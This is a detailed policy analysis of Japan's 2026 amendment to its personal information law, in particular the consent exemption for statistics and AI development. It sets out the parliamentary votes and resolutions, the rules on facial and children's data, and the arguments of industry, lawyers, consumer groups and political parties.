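| Lower-house committee, 21 May | LDP, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Centrist Reform Alliance, Sanseito |
| Lower house, 26 May | LDP, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People | Centrist Reform Alliance, Sanseito |
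| Upper-house committee, 8 July | LDP, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito, Communist Party, Okinawa no Kaze |
| Upper house, 10 July | LDP, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito, Communist Party, Okinawa no Kaze, Reiwa Shinsengumi, Social Democratic Party |

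The first row follows the law firm 三宅法律事務所, the second follows Jiji Press, and the other two follow Akahata's reports of 9 and 11 July. These lists may leave out small parties and independents. For example, Jiji Press does not mention Team Mirai in its report of 26 May, but the law firm counts the party among the bill's supporters in the lower house.

The opponents had different reasons. The Alliance's main objection was to sharing sensitive data, especially medical data, without consent, but it voted for the companion bill on state data. Sanseito, a nationalist party, opposed both bills on grounds of digital sovereignty and economic security. The Communists objected to the loss of consent and to the limits on fines.

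All three sources report majorities without giving vote totals. Members of the lower-house committee voted by standing, which shows a majority but produces no tally. The full upper house voted by push button, which records each member's vote.

### Why the Alliance opposed the bill but sponsored the resolution

The Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito created the Centrist Reform Alliance in January 2026, before a general election. Their lower-house members joined the new party, while their upper-house members stayed in the old ones. The same political camp therefore opposed the bill both times, as the Alliance in May and as the two older parties in July. Its main attempt to change the text was the upper-house amendment, which addressed the Alliance's chief complaint.

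On 21 May, the Alliance voted against the bill but joined the four parties that voted for it in sponsoring the supplementary resolution. The law firm doesn't explain why the Alliance did both, but the positions are compatible because the Alliance could not stop the bill and could still use the resolution to influence how the government would apply it. Several points in the resolution match what Alliance members had asked for in committee, including wider use of privacy-enhancing technologies and fines that would deter repeat offenders.

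But the joint text also included some of what the bill's supporters wanted. The Alliance had just voted against the bill because of the exemption for "statistics creation", yet it endorsed a request not to interpret that term so narrowly that the exemption shrinks in practice.

Something similar happened in the upper house, where seven groups sponsored the resolution. Akahata lists only four parties as voting for the bill in committee. If that list is complete, at least three of the sponsors had opposed the bill minutes earlier.

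### The two supplementary resolutions

The two resolutions each have 14 points in the same order, and four of the points are almost identical in both. In those four, the committees asked the government to keep studying rules on profiling, define clearly when a company may skip telling people about a breach, supervise firms that sell personal data under the opt-out system, and give the Commission more staff and money. The table covers the other points, except those on children and facial data.

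| Point | Lower-house committee | Upper-house committee |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafting the rules | Consult the public and organisations beforehand and reflect their views | Consult them widely |
| 2. AI and foreign law | Keep consistency with the GDPR and other foreign laws in mind, and avoid discouraging AI development too much | Also protect individuals' rights, and interpret "statistics creation" properly in light of foreign laws |
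| 3. Statistics exemption | Prevent identification of individuals through matching with other data. Do not interpret "statistics creation" narrowly. The Commission keeps track of companies' notices. | Also consider the risk that AI models identify people or infer sensitive information. The Commission monitors notices, including those of foreign companies, and demands reports where appropriate. |
| 4. Sensitive information | Ensure good security and supervision of contractors | Make this a priority for the Commission's supervision. Revise the medical guidelines and clarify how the exemption fits with doctors' duty of confidentiality. |
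| 6. Privacy-enhancing technologies | Consider incentives | Also research the technologies and promote their use |
| 7. Uses that do not go against a person's wishes | Keep them to a minimum and define them in the Commission's rules | Also name uses that are clearly unavoidable for carrying out a contract with the person |
| 12. Fines | Publish clear guidelines so that businesses are not overly cautious, and deter repeat offenders | Also review the amounts and the conditions that limit fines |
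| 13. Group lawsuits | Keep considering them for harm from unlawful handling of data | Keep considering them for harm from any handling of data |

The upper-house committee went further than the lower-house committee on supervision and on AI models. The lower-house committee had asked for measures against matching data with other records, which is a risk when someone holds a dataset. A trained model may create another risk, because a user might find out or guess something about a person from the model without seeing the dataset. The law firm 三宅法律事務所 traces the addition on AI models to expert witnesses who said that training a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) does not anonymise its data.

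The upper-house committee also cut some of the lower-house committee's wording. It replaced the request not to interpret "statistics creation" narrowly with one to interpret it properly, and it removed from the point on fines the warning about making businesses overly cautious. On group lawsuits, it dropped the word "unlawful", so the government would also have to consider remedies for people harmed by data handling that broke no rule. These omissions remove some of the lower-house committee's support for a broad exemption. The law firm's comparison focuses mainly on the additions and treats the two points on group lawsuits as nearly the same.

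This could affect the Commission's rules, which will define which AI development is low-risk enough for the exemption. Companies seeking a broad definition can cite the lower-house resolution, while consumer groups seeking a narrower one can cite the upper-house resolution. The law firm regards the later resolution as the finished version of the Diet's "homework list" for the government. That is reasonable as a forecast, but the later resolution does not legally replace the earlier one.

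Neither resolution binds the government or the Commission. A supplementary resolution states how a committee wants the government to apply a law, but is not part of the statute. A patient could not sue a hospital for ignoring the upper-house committee's fourth point, and the Commission could not fine a company for it. The defeated amendment would have excluded sensitive information from the exemption by law, while the resolution leaves it in and calls for the Commission to supervise its use closely.

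The resolutions can still carry political weight, since members can later ask ministers what they have done about each point. 三宅法律事務所 expects them to strongly influence the rules and advises companies to prepare accordingly. Anyone will be able to see whether the government has revised the medical guidelines as requested, but it will be much harder to show that it failed to "consider" incentives or group lawsuits.

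### The debate on facial data

The 2026 Act has separate rules for facial-feature data because cameras can collect it easily and without people noticing, and both conditions are part of the definition in Article 16(5). Meeting that definition does not by itself make the data sensitive personal information, so a shop can collect it without consent, but it must give notice and stop on request. Companies cannot use the opt-out system to sell or share the data.

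Members of the Alliance pointed out that people may have to provide more data to use the right to demand a stop. If a shopper asks a supermarket to delete the facial data its cameras have recorded, the supermarket may not know the shopper's name, so it has to take the shopper's facial data again and compare it with what it holds. Members of the upper house made the same point.

The government replied that a business may handle the new data temporarily to delete the old data, but may not use it for anything else. The comparison is therefore legal, but this doesn't make the request more attractive to a shopper who distrusts the supermarket. The shopper also has no easy way to check that the supermarket deleted both sets of data.

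The government also said that the Commission's rules would require signs at entrances and similar places. Both committees wanted clear notices near cameras and sensors as well, and the upper-house committee also wanted notices where the people a device detects can easily see them. In a department store with a facial-recognition camera on the fourth floor, a sign at the street entrance might satisfy the government's plan but not the committees' requests. Both committees also asked the government to work out how to make the notices effective because, they said, people have little chance to intervene when a camera collects their data.

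There are exceptions to both the duty to give notice and the right to demand a stop, including for criminal investigations and national security.

### The debate on children's data

The government gave three reasons for choosing 16 as the cutoff. Japan's Code of Civil Procedure uses the same age for deciding which witnesses take an oath. The GDPR's standard age for children's consent is also 16, though EU member states may set it as low as 13. The Commission's guidelines already called for a parent's consent for children up to roughly 12 to 15, and the government wanted a clearer limit.

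Even with a clear age limit, a company may not know how old its users are. A game company that doesn't ask cannot know when it needs a parent's consent, but if it asks every player for an identity document, it collects far more personal information than the game requires. The government said no single method of checking age would suit every service, and promised guidelines with examples and factors to consider.

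Members also worried about parents who abuse their children or partners. The 2026 Act lets a child's legal representative consent on the child's behalf, and that person may be the abuser. According to the government, a parent loses this power only if a court has removed or suspended their parental authority. A father whose family has left because of his violence could therefore consent to a company's use of his child's data until a court acts. Article 58-3 requires businesses to give priority to the child's best interests, which might be a reason to refuse his consent, but a company would first have to know about the violence.

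Another concern was profiling, where a company could combine parents' income with children's school results and treat some children worse because of what it infers. Members of the Alliance in the lower house and of the Democratic Party for the People in the upper house were among those who raised problems with children's data. The government answered that the APPI's existing ban on improper use could cover the development or use of AI that leads to unlawful discrimination. Because this answer is limited to unlawful discrimination, it is far from clear that the ban would apply if a tutoring company offered its best courses only to children it expected to do well.

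Both committees asked the government to put children's best interests first, in line with the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, and to ensure that schools and nurseries know the rules. They also wanted flexible ways of obtaining consent, to avoid overburdening families and businesses. The upper-house committee also asked the government to consider a child's age and other circumstances. The Act's limit stays at 16, so any difference between the treatment of a 6-year-old and a 15-year-old would have to come from the guidelines or from a company's own practice.

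### When the Act takes effect

The government promulgated the Act on 17 July 2026, which fixed the dates for its different parts:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 17 July 2026 | Provisions that let the government prepare orders and rules |
| 17 January 2027 | Some of the penalty provisions |
| A date the cabinet will set, no later than 16 July 2028 | The main part, including the statistics exemption, the rules on facial data and contractors, and administrative fines |
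| A separate date that the cabinet will set | Provisions that depend on other laws |

Under a provision that takes effect in January 2027, anyone who receives personal data through the opt-out system must not lie when the seller asks who they are and what they want it for. The penalty for lying is up to 100,000 yen. It is separate from the administrative fines, which take effect with the main part of the Act.

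Some transitional rules help organisations that already hold data. Notices given and consents obtained for facial data before the main part of the amendments takes effect will remain valid if they meet the new standard. In some cases, consent already given by a child under 16 will count as a parent's consent. Contractors get no such help, so companies with long cloud or outsourcing contracts may need to revise them before the new rules start. The Commission cannot impose administrative fines for anything a company did before the fines take effect.

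## The case for the law: government, supporting parties and industry

The Commission defended the 2026 Act by arguing that consent protects people very little when their data ends up only in statistics. The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, argued that requiring consent obstructs domestic AI development that Japan needs. Business groups had long asked for more exceptions to consent. They got one in the Act, but with several conditions they had asked the Commission to drop. They gave many examples of how they would use shared data, but much less evidence that the old rules had held back Japanese AI.

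### Why ask for consent at all?

The Commission's secretary-general explained the reasoning to the cabinet's data study group in January 2026, according to the minutes of the デジタル行財政改革会議. When a company passes on someone's data, it goes to a business that the person doesn't know, so the law makes the company ask their permission each time. That makes sense if the recipient might try to sell them something, or assess them and treat them worse than others. A developer looking for patterns in a large body of data does neither. The secretary-general saw no need to treat these uses alike and thought it reasonable to vary the rules with the risk.

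On this view, consent is meant to prevent particular harms, and statistics don't cause those harms. One respondent to the 2025 proposals, unnamed in the Commission's summary of replies, went further and argued that the APPI had given consent great weight without anyone properly checking whether it protected people, and had required it even where it did nothing for them.

The old rules can produce odd results. A pharmacy chain may use a customer's purchase history to send her coupons without her consent, as long as marketing is among its stated purposes. But it needs her consent to give the same history to a developer who will forecast sales of cold medicine, even though the forecast affects her far less than the coupons do. The APPI requires consent because the data changes hands, regardless of how the recipient uses it. Supporters can fairly say that whether data changes hands is a poor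 guide to harm, at least when the recipient keeps its promises.

### When asking is impractical

The secretary-general said that sensitive information gets into data from the web even when developers set their filters carefully. A respondent in 2025 argued that the law should assume a training dataset contains some, because proving that it contains none is extremely difficult. Consent seems unworkable here, since developers cannot ask people whose data they do not know they have.

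Companies that pool their records, by contrast, know whom to ask for consent. A retailer knows who its cardholders are, and a hospital meets its patients. But asking so many people is difficult and expensive, and some have moved or stopped being customers. Companies could avoid asking by anonymising the records first, but the Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business federation focused on the digital economy, argued in its submission of 15 April 2025 that this could make the data less useful. If the law accepted only strict methods of anonymisation, AI models might not learn enough from the data and statistics might become less accurate.

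The association also said that its members want to match personal data held by several businesses before analysing it. Matching usually requires an identifier that the datasets share, so there is a practical reason not to remove every identifier beforehand. But this kind of processing worries critics, and Watanabe doubts that the exemption allows it for individual shoppers. The impracticality argument is therefore strongest for crawling and weaker for a hospital that could ask its current patients at reception.

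### Domestic AI

When the cabinet approved the bill in April 2026, Matsumoto said that using sensitive personal data without consent was important for developing domestic AI models, according to Digital Watch's *Japan approves APPI amendment bill on personal data, AI training, and fines*. He said the bill balanced this aim against new fines and stronger protection for children's data and facial data. The cabinet had already tied the amendment to national recovery through its AI Basic Plan, whose subtitle is about Japan's resurgence through trustworthy AI.

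Supporters of the law broadly argue that AI improves with more and better training data, as one respondent told the Commission in 2025, so a country with an AI strategy needs rules that let organisations share data. They say that hospitals and companies separately hold much of the useful data about Japanese patients and consumers, and that if they cannot combine it, Japanese developers lose a possible advantage over foreign ones.

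Business had been describing the stakes in stronger terms. In policy slides from February 2025, the Japan Association of New Economy said that Japan's digital trade deficit had more than tripled in ten years. It warned that the country would become a colony of the "hyperscalers", companies with enormous server capacity. It blamed taxes and regulation that had failed to adapt, and called for five reforms, including changes to tax, regulation, immigration and working practices. Privacy law was at most one part of these proposals.

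### A route with conditions

Supporters also deny that the Act is deregulation. The law firm 三宅法律事務所 describes the exemption as an extra route with high transparency and tight restrictions, which companies may use if they take on conditions and responsibilities in return. In his commentary on the promulgated Act, 渡邉 calls the whole law a structural reform that is neither simple loosening nor simple tightening.

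The law's design supports the lawyers' interpretation. A company that omits the public notice or the written agreement loses the exemption. Sharing the data is then an ordinary breach of Article 27(1), unless the company has consent or another exception applies. Misusing data obtained under the exemption is also one of the few violations that can lead to an administrative fine.

The government preferred these controls to checking companies in advance. Opponents pointed out that the law on medical data for research admits only certified businesses, and asked why the exemption should be open to anyone. The government replied that certification would restrict entry and undermine the purpose of promoting data use. The secretary-general pointed industries that want to go further to the accredited organisations that the APPI already recognises, which write privacy rules for their members and have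 mild powers to guide them.

"Adding a route" is a fair description for companies, which keep their old options. For patients, though, the rule is looser. They could previously refuse to let a hospital share their records for AI development, unless an exception applied. Under the new route they cannot refuse, so its conditions have to make up for that loss.

### The supporting parties

In the lower house, members of the governing LDP and Japan Innovation Party (Ishin) argued that the bill would help speed up data-driven business (Sakamaki, 2026, *Japanese lawmakers clash over AI-related privacy risks in data-protection bill*). 三宅法律事務所 groups the LDP and Ishin with the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai, and says all four were sympathetic to promoting data use and wanted the government to write proper rules and guidelines and enforce them effectively. In the upper house, the governing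 parties again stressed the value of data use and the need for a regulator able to enforce the law.

The supporters cared about the risks but accepted that the government would address them after the vote, in rules and guidelines. The Centrist Reform Alliance wanted more of the protections settled before the vote.

Some supporters also worried about who would benefit. Lawmakers, including members of the Democratic Party for the People in the lower house and of Sanseito, which opposed the bill, in the upper house, asked about businesses linked to foreign intelligence services and about Japan becoming a "digital colony". They also raised the idea of a register of foreign agents. The government answered that the exemption does not relax the rules on sending data abroad, and that security duties and cooperation with foreign authorities would prevent an uncontrolled outflow.

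### What business wanted to do with the data

In April 2024, eight business groups, including Keidanren, the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry and the Japan IT Federation, submitted a joint opinion on the review. They feared that reviewing the law every three years would keep adding restrictions before companies had adapted to the previous ones. They also asked the Commission to simplify the APPI's overlapping categories of data. The 2026 Act instead adds new categories for facial features and contact details.

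The proposals of early 2025 changed their tone. Keidanren's submission of 15 April 2025 welcomed the Commission's wider list of issues, which it said had finally brought the debate to the starting line. The Japan Association of New Economy supported the direction too, and its submission offered some unusually concrete examples of what companies had in mind:

- A contractor that processes data for several hospitals and care homes combines their records, analyses them and publishes a research paper.
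- The contractor trains a generative AI model on the records. The model suggests exercise and meals suited to each user's situation, and the contractor sells it to hospitals and care homes.
- Companies in one corporate group analyse their customers' behaviour to build an algorithm for delivering advertisements. They remove any link to individuals from the algorithm, then use it across the group.
- Competitors train a shared model on records of legitimate and fraudulent use, and each uses it to detect fraud.

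Only the research paper is statistics in the everyday sense. Each of the other three projects produces a model that companies then apply to individuals, whether to plan their meals, choose advertisements for them or flag their payments as suspicious. Scoring individuals and advertising to them fall outside the exemption, but a company could argue that only training the general model needs the exemption, because applying it to customers is a separate activity. That distinction is reasonable for fraud detection, where a model may contain general patterns and nothing about a particular cardholder. But if the Commission accepts it everywhere, many personalised services could be built on data shared without consent. The association warned that the range of uses would shrink if the limits on purpose also applied to the finished model.

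The association also acknowledged a difficulty in the government's case. The Commission's argument assumes results that no longer correspond to particular people, but the association noted that, according to some, completely removing personal information from an AI model is difficult. It asked the Commission to allow such training anyway, provided that developers take steps to stop the model from revealing personal information, for example with privacy-enhancing technologies. It was therefore arguing that a small remaining risk is tolerable, which is a weaker claim than saying that there is none.

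### The AI and IT associations

The Japan Deep Learning Association, the AI Governance Association, the Japan IT Federation and the electronics industry's association were among the 22 organisations that replied to the Commission in 2025. The Commission's summary doesn't show which organisation made which comment. All 22 are Japanese, and none is a foreign chamber of commerce.

One comment proposed treating AI technology, including generative AI, as basically equivalent to statistics, and asked the Commission to identify any exceptions quickly. Another asked it to consult companies that build large language models before settling the details. A third complained that developers would still have to anonymise or pseudonymise their input and guarantee in advance that nothing would leak, which it said did not reflect how developers work.

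The Act reverses the default proposed in the first comment, under which a new method would have qualified unless the Commission excluded it. Under the Act, a developer's new method must fit a type on the Commission's list of low-risk types.

Support also came from 次世代基盤政策研究所, a policy institute whose head, Akira Morita, chaired the cabinet's data study group. In *個人情報保護委員会「個人情報保護法の制度的課題に対する考え方（案）について（個人データ等の取扱いにおける本人関与に係る規律の在り方）」に関する NFI の理解と今後への提言* (2025), the institute welcomed the new approach to consent but wanted the Commission to set out the governance rules at the same time, in legislation that both individuals and businesses could understand. The conditions in Article 30-2 partly meet this request, but the Commission still has to write much of the detail.

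### What the Act granted and refused

The table compares the main requests of April 2025 with the Act.

| Request | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow sharing without consent for statistics and AI development | Keidanren, Association of New Economy | Granted, with conditions |
| Do not limit the exemption to "general-purpose" results | Keidanren | Largely granted. The definition refers to trends and characteristics, but adds a low-risk test. |
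| Specify which AI development qualifies | Keidanren | Left to the Commission's rules |
| Let a recipient pass the data on if the next recipient accepts the same limits | Keidanren | Refused |
| Allow collection of public sensitive information without a published notice | Keidanren | Refused |
| Let notices describe recipients in general terms | Keidanren | Refused, since both parties must publish their names |
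| Accept a recipient's standard terms as the written agreement | Association of New Economy | Not settled in the Act, which accepts electronic records |
| Create no special rules for facial-feature data | Association of New Economy | Refused |
| Let families stop the use of children's data only after a violation | Keidanren | Refused, with some exceptions |
| Introduce no administrative fines | Association of New Economy | Refused, but the Commission narrowed them |
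| Introduce no group lawsuits | Association of New Economy | Granted for now |

Business therefore got the main thing it wanted but lost most of the arguments about conditions. Keidanren's argument about passing data on was consistent with the Commission's own reasoning: if statistics do little harm, a second recipient that accepts the same limits should be no more dangerous than the first. The Commission's ban still makes sense, because each extra copy of the records is another place they can leak from, and every transfer makes it harder to find out who has them.

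### The disagreement over notices

Both groups disliked the duty to publish notices. Keidanren said that companies testing an idea before launching a product may need to keep their partners secret. It suggested that the data provider could supervise the recipient instead. The Japan Association of New Economy reported a concern that advance notice would attract negative reactions and press coverage, and so stop projects that posed little real risk.

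The notices are meant to make companies answerable to the public, and a company that fears the reaction has a reason to choose a project it can defend. It might well drop a harmless hospital project after one hostile headline, but if the Commission had removed the notices, companies could have shared people's data without their consent and without any way for them to find out. Supervision by the provider would be a poor substitute, since the provider may have a commercial interest in the same project.

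### Fines, group lawsuits and later rules

The Japan Association of New Economy strongly opposed fines. It argued that Japan had not yet established a framework for using data and that fines would only make companies more timid. It accepted that list brokers who supply criminals might be a real problem, but thought the proposed range of violations went far beyond them. Keidanren was more reserved, and its April submission left enforcement for separate, careful discussion. An unnamed respondent in the Commission's summary doubted that fines discourage data use. This respondent said that the United States leads the world in using data and has civil penalties under federal consumer law and California's privacy law.

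Business and technology groups had opposed the earlier plans, according to Digital Watch. The Commission said it decided not to fine companies for poor security because the criteria were vague. Companies had also complained about vagueness, so the decision may also have been a concession to them. In the Diet, the government defended the modest result as a "small start" for a new system, which it would re-examine after three years.

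The association made two arguments about group lawsuits. First, it said outsiders can see an unfair contract term but often can't see a breach of privacy law, so a consumer organisation might make demands of a company that had nothing to do with the problem. Second, it said consumer organisations could already seek compensation for distress if a company acted deliberately, or if people had also lost money. It thought existing law left out only negligent leaks without financial loss, and that the government should first see how that law worked. If that is right, consumer organisations could already seek compensation for distress caused by deliberate misuse of pooled records, but this would not help those that want a court to stop the misuse before anyone suffers harm.

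The Commission did not adopt either argument when it explained why it had shelved group lawsuits, and the government told the Diet that it would keep working on the legal questions.

Keidanren also complained that the Commission had left most practical details to later rules, guidelines and official answers to questions. It wanted wording clear enough for a company to tell whether it could share data. For example, it asked for confirmation that analysing patients by disease and treatment counts as statistics creation. The Commission did not put this in the Act, and its later low-risk test left even more to the rules.

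### Did consent rules hold back Japanese AI?

The best evidence for the law comes from medicine. In a study group of the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council (デジタル行財政改革会議), the drug industry representative who raised the problem of unclear patient consent said it had made public bodies hesitate to release data in quite a lot of cases. His testimony is specific and credible, though he gave no figures. Better consent forms could solve part of the problem for future patients.

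Keidanren also said industrial use of data was making no progress under the APPI's older public health exception. It blamed the Commission's guidance, which covered "research" into new drugs and treatments but not "development" or safety monitoring after a product goes on sale. The complaint shows that privacy rules can obstruct useful work, but it concerns a different exception from the one for statistics, and the Commission could have changed its guidance without a new law.

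In March 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy gave the Cabinet Office examples of rules that hinder the use of AI. One example involved a member company's system that predicts the behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia from vital signs, conditions in the home and past care records. The system was about 80% accurate and also suggested care that could prevent the symptoms. The company had developed it in a publicly commissioned research project and was preparing to sell it. The old consent rules had not prevented the company from building a medical AI system, whatever obstacles it faced afterwards.

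For language models, the old rules seem to have created legal risk more than a shortage of data. A respondent in the Commission's summary said that developers already widely train AI on documents and web pages containing personal information, and asked the Commission not to throw this practice into confusion. Legal risk may still deter a cautious Japanese company more than a foreign one with a large legal department, but the submissions contain no evidence of that.

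In their April 2025 submissions, neither Keidanren nor the Japan Association of New Economy counted abandoned projects or compared Japan with countries that have different consent rules. The association acknowledged that it had not yet gathered a complete set of uses. Another respondent pointed out that Japanese law already allows wider handling of personal information than the GDPR does, which makes it harder to blame the APPI for Japan's position in AI. Business groups also applied a double standard. The association wanted proof that new restrictions were necessary, but supported the exemption largely because of what companies might do with it.

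When the study group discussed the companion scheme for state data, some members wondered how much demand there was. In January 2026 a representative of a consumer advisers' association recalled the common complaint that the APPI was blocking data use, and hoped that companies would actually come forward with plans once that obstacle was gone. A lawyer in the group recalled that demand had been hard to find. These doubts about the companion scheme apply only indirectly to the exemption.

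Even if the exemption speeds up AI development, it does not favour Japanese developers. Foreign companies can use it if they can comply with Japanese law, and the government told the Diet that it had no present plans to restrict access for companies from countries that don't offer the same in return. A large American developer could sign an agreement with a Japanese hospital as easily as a Tokyo start-up, and might pay more. Matsumoto's argument holds only if domestic companies would gain most for some other reason, such as closer ties to hospitals or better knowledge of Japanese.

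The evidence supports a narrower claim than his, that unclear consent rules have delayed some work with medical data, and probably with pooled company data too. Projects that companies never started leave few records, so a lack of figures does not prove that the rules had little effect. Once the exemption takes effect, the notices that business tried to weaken will provide better evidence. They must name both the provider and the recipient, so anyone will be able to count the projects and see how many of the developers are Japanese.

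## The case against: lawyers, consumer groups and opposition parties

Most critics of the 2026 Act objected that organisations can share sensitive data without asking the people it describes. Sanseito, the nationalist party, objected mainly that the data could end up under foreign control. These complaints call for different remedies, since requiring AI developers to be Japanese would do little for a patient who wants to keep her medical history from them. Lawyers also argued that even if finished statistics are harmless, companies have to copy and store records about individuals to make them. The government has only partly answered this argument.

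### The bar federation's demands

The Japan Federation of Bar Associations (日本弁護士連合会), which every practising lawyer in Japan has to join, issued an opinion on the bill on 16 April 2026, nine days after the cabinet approved it. The federation asked for:

- protection against leaks in the period before the data becomes statistics;
- a right for people to have the use of their data stopped without proving a violation;
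- a narrower exemption, with limits on the statistics that come out of it.

None of the federation's demands would require a company to ask millions of people for permission, so the argument that asking is impractical does not rebut them. That argument does apply to critics who want the old consent rule back.

The federation had already given the Commission its views during the review, as the Commission's summary of replies from April 2025 shows. The Japan Lawyers Association for Freedom (自由法曹団), a much smaller campaign group, protested on 10 July 2026, the day the bill became law.

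### Leaks before the data becomes statistics

In the earlier example, three retail chains send their loyalty-card records to an AI developer, which builds a model to forecast sales. The developer may hold millions of entries about individual shoppers for months before finishing the model.

Suppose, for illustration, that any company holding customer records has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year. A supermarket customer's risk rises from 2% when only the supermarket has her record to almost 4% when the developer has a copy too. A leak at the developer would also be bigger, because it would expose the customers of all three chains.

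When expert witnesses raised the risks in the Diet, the government answered that developers must process the data until it is no longer information about individuals. Because this goes further than pseudonymising or anonymising the data, the government called the risk of leaks and re-identification extremely low, according to 三宅法律事務所. That answer may be fair for the finished statistics, but it doesn't address the theft of files before training begins. For that period, the government is relying on the duty to keep data secure and on planned rules for deleting unneeded items. Both should reduce the damage, though how much depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

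Asking customers to consent to a transfer would not make a leak less likely, though it would let them choose whether to take the risk. The risk of leaks is therefore a stronger argument for better security and fewer identifiable records than for the old consent rule.

Harumichi Yuasa (湯淺, 2026), who heads Meiji University's graduate school of governance, warned of crime in an article for the business publisher Toyo Keizai on 1 September, *｢個人情報保護法改正｣でAI開発は進むが･･･*. According to its headline, the amendment will advance AI development, but using data without consent raises the risk of privacy violations and crime. The risk of crime is separate from the risk that a developer breaks its agreement, because criminals can also steal data from developers that keep theirs.

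Data leaks that autumn made the worry more pressing. In early October, the brokerage Daiwa Securities disclosed that a hacked server had put the data of more than 100,000 customers at risk, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest. On 13 November, Communist lawmakers pointed to a surge in large leaks and asked the government and the Commission to adopt a privacy policy designed for "AI attacks", the party's newspaper Akahata reported. The exemption cannot have caused these leaks, because it has not taken effect, but it will rely on the same kind of corporate security that failed in them.

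### A right to say no

The 2026 Act includes a right similar to the one the bar federation wanted, but only for facial-feature data and the data of children under 16. An adult whose hospital shares her medical history under the exemption has no such right, even if she sees the published notice.

This difference is hard to defend. Cameras can measure a face without the person knowing, but a hospital can also pass a medical history to a software company without the patient knowing, unless she happens to read the notice. If she has to prove a violation before she can stop the use, she needs evidence from the company's systems, which she cannot inspect.

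In a chart of 13 June 2026, the office of opposition politician Ryo Koriyama (郡山りょう事務所) contrasts the 2026 bill with earlier amendments that strengthened the APPI, including a stronger right in 2020 to have a company stop using data or erase it. The office fears the bill could weaken the law. The chart also includes the 2015 rules on anonymised data, which gave companies more freedom to use data, so earlier amendments had not all tightened the law. However, anonymised data no longer identifies anyone, whereas the 2026 exemption can cover names.

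A right to refuse would be less work for companies than a consent requirement. A hospital would only have to remove the records of patients who object before it sends the file, instead of contacting every patient. In its 2023 warning, the Commission already asked OpenAI to respect similar requests about web crawling.

There are some real difficulties:

- If a developer has deleted the names, it may not be able to find the record of a person who objects.
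- Removing a record from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it. 三宅法律事務所 lists "unlearning", which makes a model forget particular data afterwards, among the privacy-enhancing technologies, but a company would have to apply it to the model separately.
- The people who object may differ from the rest. If many patients with a stigmatised disease refuse, a model will be worse at recognising that disease.

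The first two difficulties mostly disappear if people can object before the transfer, while the hospital still knows whose records are whose. Society might accept the third for some kinds of data and not for others. None of them seems a good reason to deny people any right to refuse.

### Limits on the finished statistics

A privacy law might limit statistics that identify nobody because general findings can still affect individuals. Suppose pooled pharmacy and supermarket records show that people who buy certain foods are more likely to develop diabetes. An insurer that learns this could charge higher premiums to applicants who buy those foods. Even applicants whose records were never in the dataset could be charged more, so a right to withdraw records from it would not protect them.

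The Act controls this only at the start of a project. Its low-risk condition lets the Commission exclude analysis intended for discrimination or selection, and the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe expects the Commission to use it that way. This would exclude a project that states such an aim in its public notice, but the condition would be much harder to apply to a harmless study of diet whose results somebody later uses for another purpose.

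A rule broad enough to stop the insurer, as the federation demands, might also hinder public health researchers, who rely on the same kind of finding. It would probably make more sense to regulate how insurers and employers may treat individuals than to regulate averages. Japan's privacy law does little to restrict that treatment, as the dispute over profiling shows.

### The consumer groups

Nine consumer groups sent a joint opinion on 30 April 2026. Three are national, among them the liaison body 全国消費者団体連絡会 and the housewives' federation 主婦連合会, which had both replied to the Commission's review in 2025. The other six are regional. 消費者委員会 (2026), the government's advisory panel on consumer affairs, published a summary of their objections:

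| Subject | The groups' objection |
|---|---|
| Consent | The bill widens the exceptions under broad headings such as AI development and statistics |
| Sensitive data | It relaxes the rules for the information that needs the most care |
| Profiling | It does too little about algorithms that discriminate against people or steer them to their disadvantage |
| Breach notices | Companies can leave more breaches unreported to the people affected |
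| Facial data | Companies should have to say whether they captured someone's face, even if they discarded the data at once |
| Children | There was too little debate about the age limit of 16 and the choice of legal representatives |
| Fines | They apply only to malicious businesses and not to poor security |
| Court orders | Consumer organisations still cannot ask a court to stop a violation |
| Compensation | There is no collective remedy for the people harmed |

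Some of these objections matter more in combination. Under the exemption, a hospital can share a patient's record with a company without asking her. If the company then has a leak, the new rule on breach notices may in some cases let it avoid telling her. She might therefore not hear directly about either the transfer or the leak.

The objection about facial data is also practical. A shopper who asks a store about its cameras needs to know whether they measured her face. If a company that deletes the measurements immediately does not have to answer, she cannot tell it apart from a company with ordinary security cameras.

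The groups' comparison of the bill with a 2024 expert report is weaker. The expert panel left the question of group lawsuits open, but the groups say its report treated court orders and collective compensation as indispensable and that the bill fell far short of it. Some of what they attribute to the panel, such as the concern about profiling, may come from the Commission's other work that year. They are right, however, that the Commission's emphasis had moved from protecting individuals towards data use.

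The July issue of the magazine FACTA also criticised how the bill came about, saying that such an important change had advanced almost out of public sight. This criticism has some basis, as there was no open consultation on the exemption and the Diet's expert witnesses spoke only after the cabinet had settled the text.

### Consent as a right

The Communist Party had the most far-reaching objection. In an editorial of 25 June 2026, its newspaper Akahata called the sharing of medical histories with names and addresses a violation of privacy, which it described as a basic human right. On this view, a transfer can wrong a patient even if nobody misuses her record. The Commission defended the exemption by comparing how much harm different uses cause, which only partly addressed the objection. Proof that a developer will produce only statistics answers the worry about harm, but the patient still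 has no choice about whether her record is shared.

The bar federation seems to share this view of privacy, at least for medicine. In *医療等情報の利活用の在り方に関する意見書*, an opinion of 16 July 2026, it called for a medical privacy law stating that the protection of personal information is itself a basic human right. The opinion concerns a separate plan to link medical databases, remove identifying details and open the data to many uses. The government hopes to submit any necessary bill for this plan in 2027. The federation wants the privacy law and a law on patients' rights in place before the system starts.

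Few people apply the principle without exceptions, and the APPI already had several, so the disagreement is about what can justify one. The older exceptions mostly depend on an urgent need or another law. The new one has no test of public benefit, so a retailer trying to increase sales qualifies on the same terms as a cancer researcher. FACTA objects in its headline to "commercial use" without consent, and a critic who accepts exceptions for medicine could still make that objection.

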